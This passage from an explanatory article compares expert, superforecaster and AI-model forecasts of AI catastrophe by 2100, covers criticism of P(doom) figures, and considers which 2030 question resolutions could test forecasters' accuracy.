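| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

LEAP's experts gave 5% for 2100, less than half the 12% that the XPT's experts gave in 2022, even though AI had beaten expectations for nearly four years in between. The 5% is about 2.4 times the XPT superforecasters' figure, and the XPT experts' 12% is 2.4 times the 5%, so in terms of ratios LEAP's experts are almost exactly halfway between the two XPT groups.

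The two medians came from different people, so this need not mean that anyone became less worried. The XPT's catastrophe median came from 30 AI experts whom FRI had recruited somewhat haphazardly, while LEAP's comes from a larger panel that FRI chose more carefully. The most likely explanation is that the XPT's experts were more worried than AI experts in general, as some readers who sided with the superforecasters had suspected in 2023. Even so, those experts were proving better than the superforecasters at predicting AI.

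LEAP also shows why the argument can't ignore AI progress altogether. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts how likely an AI catastrophe was by 2100, their median was 2% assuming slow progress up to 2030 and 10% assuming rapid progress. Rapid progress here means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, which goes far beyond winning a mathematics medal. Still, anyone who underestimated AI's speed in 2022 and accepts the experts' fivefold increase has some reason to raise their estimate of the danger.

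Forecasters agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, whether or not they expected it to end in catastrophe. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and push governments to act. The XPT's participants had argued about much the same question, and faster progress on tests has not settled it.

The AI models' 12.3% nearly matches the XPT experts' 12%. Although an AI model matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting test in July 2026, this agreement may not be independent support, because the models may have learned from the same published arguments and estimates that people have been repeating since 2023. All four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%.

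AI forecasters' record has the same limits as the superforecasters'. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with FRI staff, Alexander (2026) argues that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. Readers in 2023 had asked the same thing about superforecasters. AI can answer thousands of test questions without the boredom that limits people, so researchers may be able to measure the decline over a few years, though they still can't score AI on extinction.

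Some columnists dismissed all such numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a figure sounds scientific and lends authority to an otherwise wild claim without data behind it. Shendruk also gives the forecast's date as 2030, about six years too early. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes a similar complaint more humorously, suggesting that people who can't keep track of all the considerations just make up a number.

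Both writers criticize one researcher's stated belief, which is easier to criticize than the XPT. Its participants had to explain their numbers to people who disagreed, and FRI could later score some of their other forecasts. Those scores are data, but only about AI progress and climate technology, so the columnists' complaint still applies to using them to judge the extinction forecasts.

### What 2030 can settle

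The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to look again at whether accuracy is related to forecasters' long-run views, this time using forecasts made about eight years ahead. One question is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

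If Bostrom does so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, because the experts also thought the event unlikely. Only five AI experts answered the question, and it depends on one philosopher's opinion, so even a ratio of 9 to 1 would overstate how much the result shows about experts in general.

The forecasts of extinction by 2030 will be even less informative. The experts gave AI extinction a 0.02% chance by then, and the superforecasters gave it 0.0001%. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour will be about 1.0002 to 1.

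By 2030 FRI will also be able to check forecasts of how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of the US economy consists of software and information services. These may be more relevant to the argument about extinction than test scores are, because they measure how far AI has changed the world outside the laboratory. So far, the people who expected little such change have been right.
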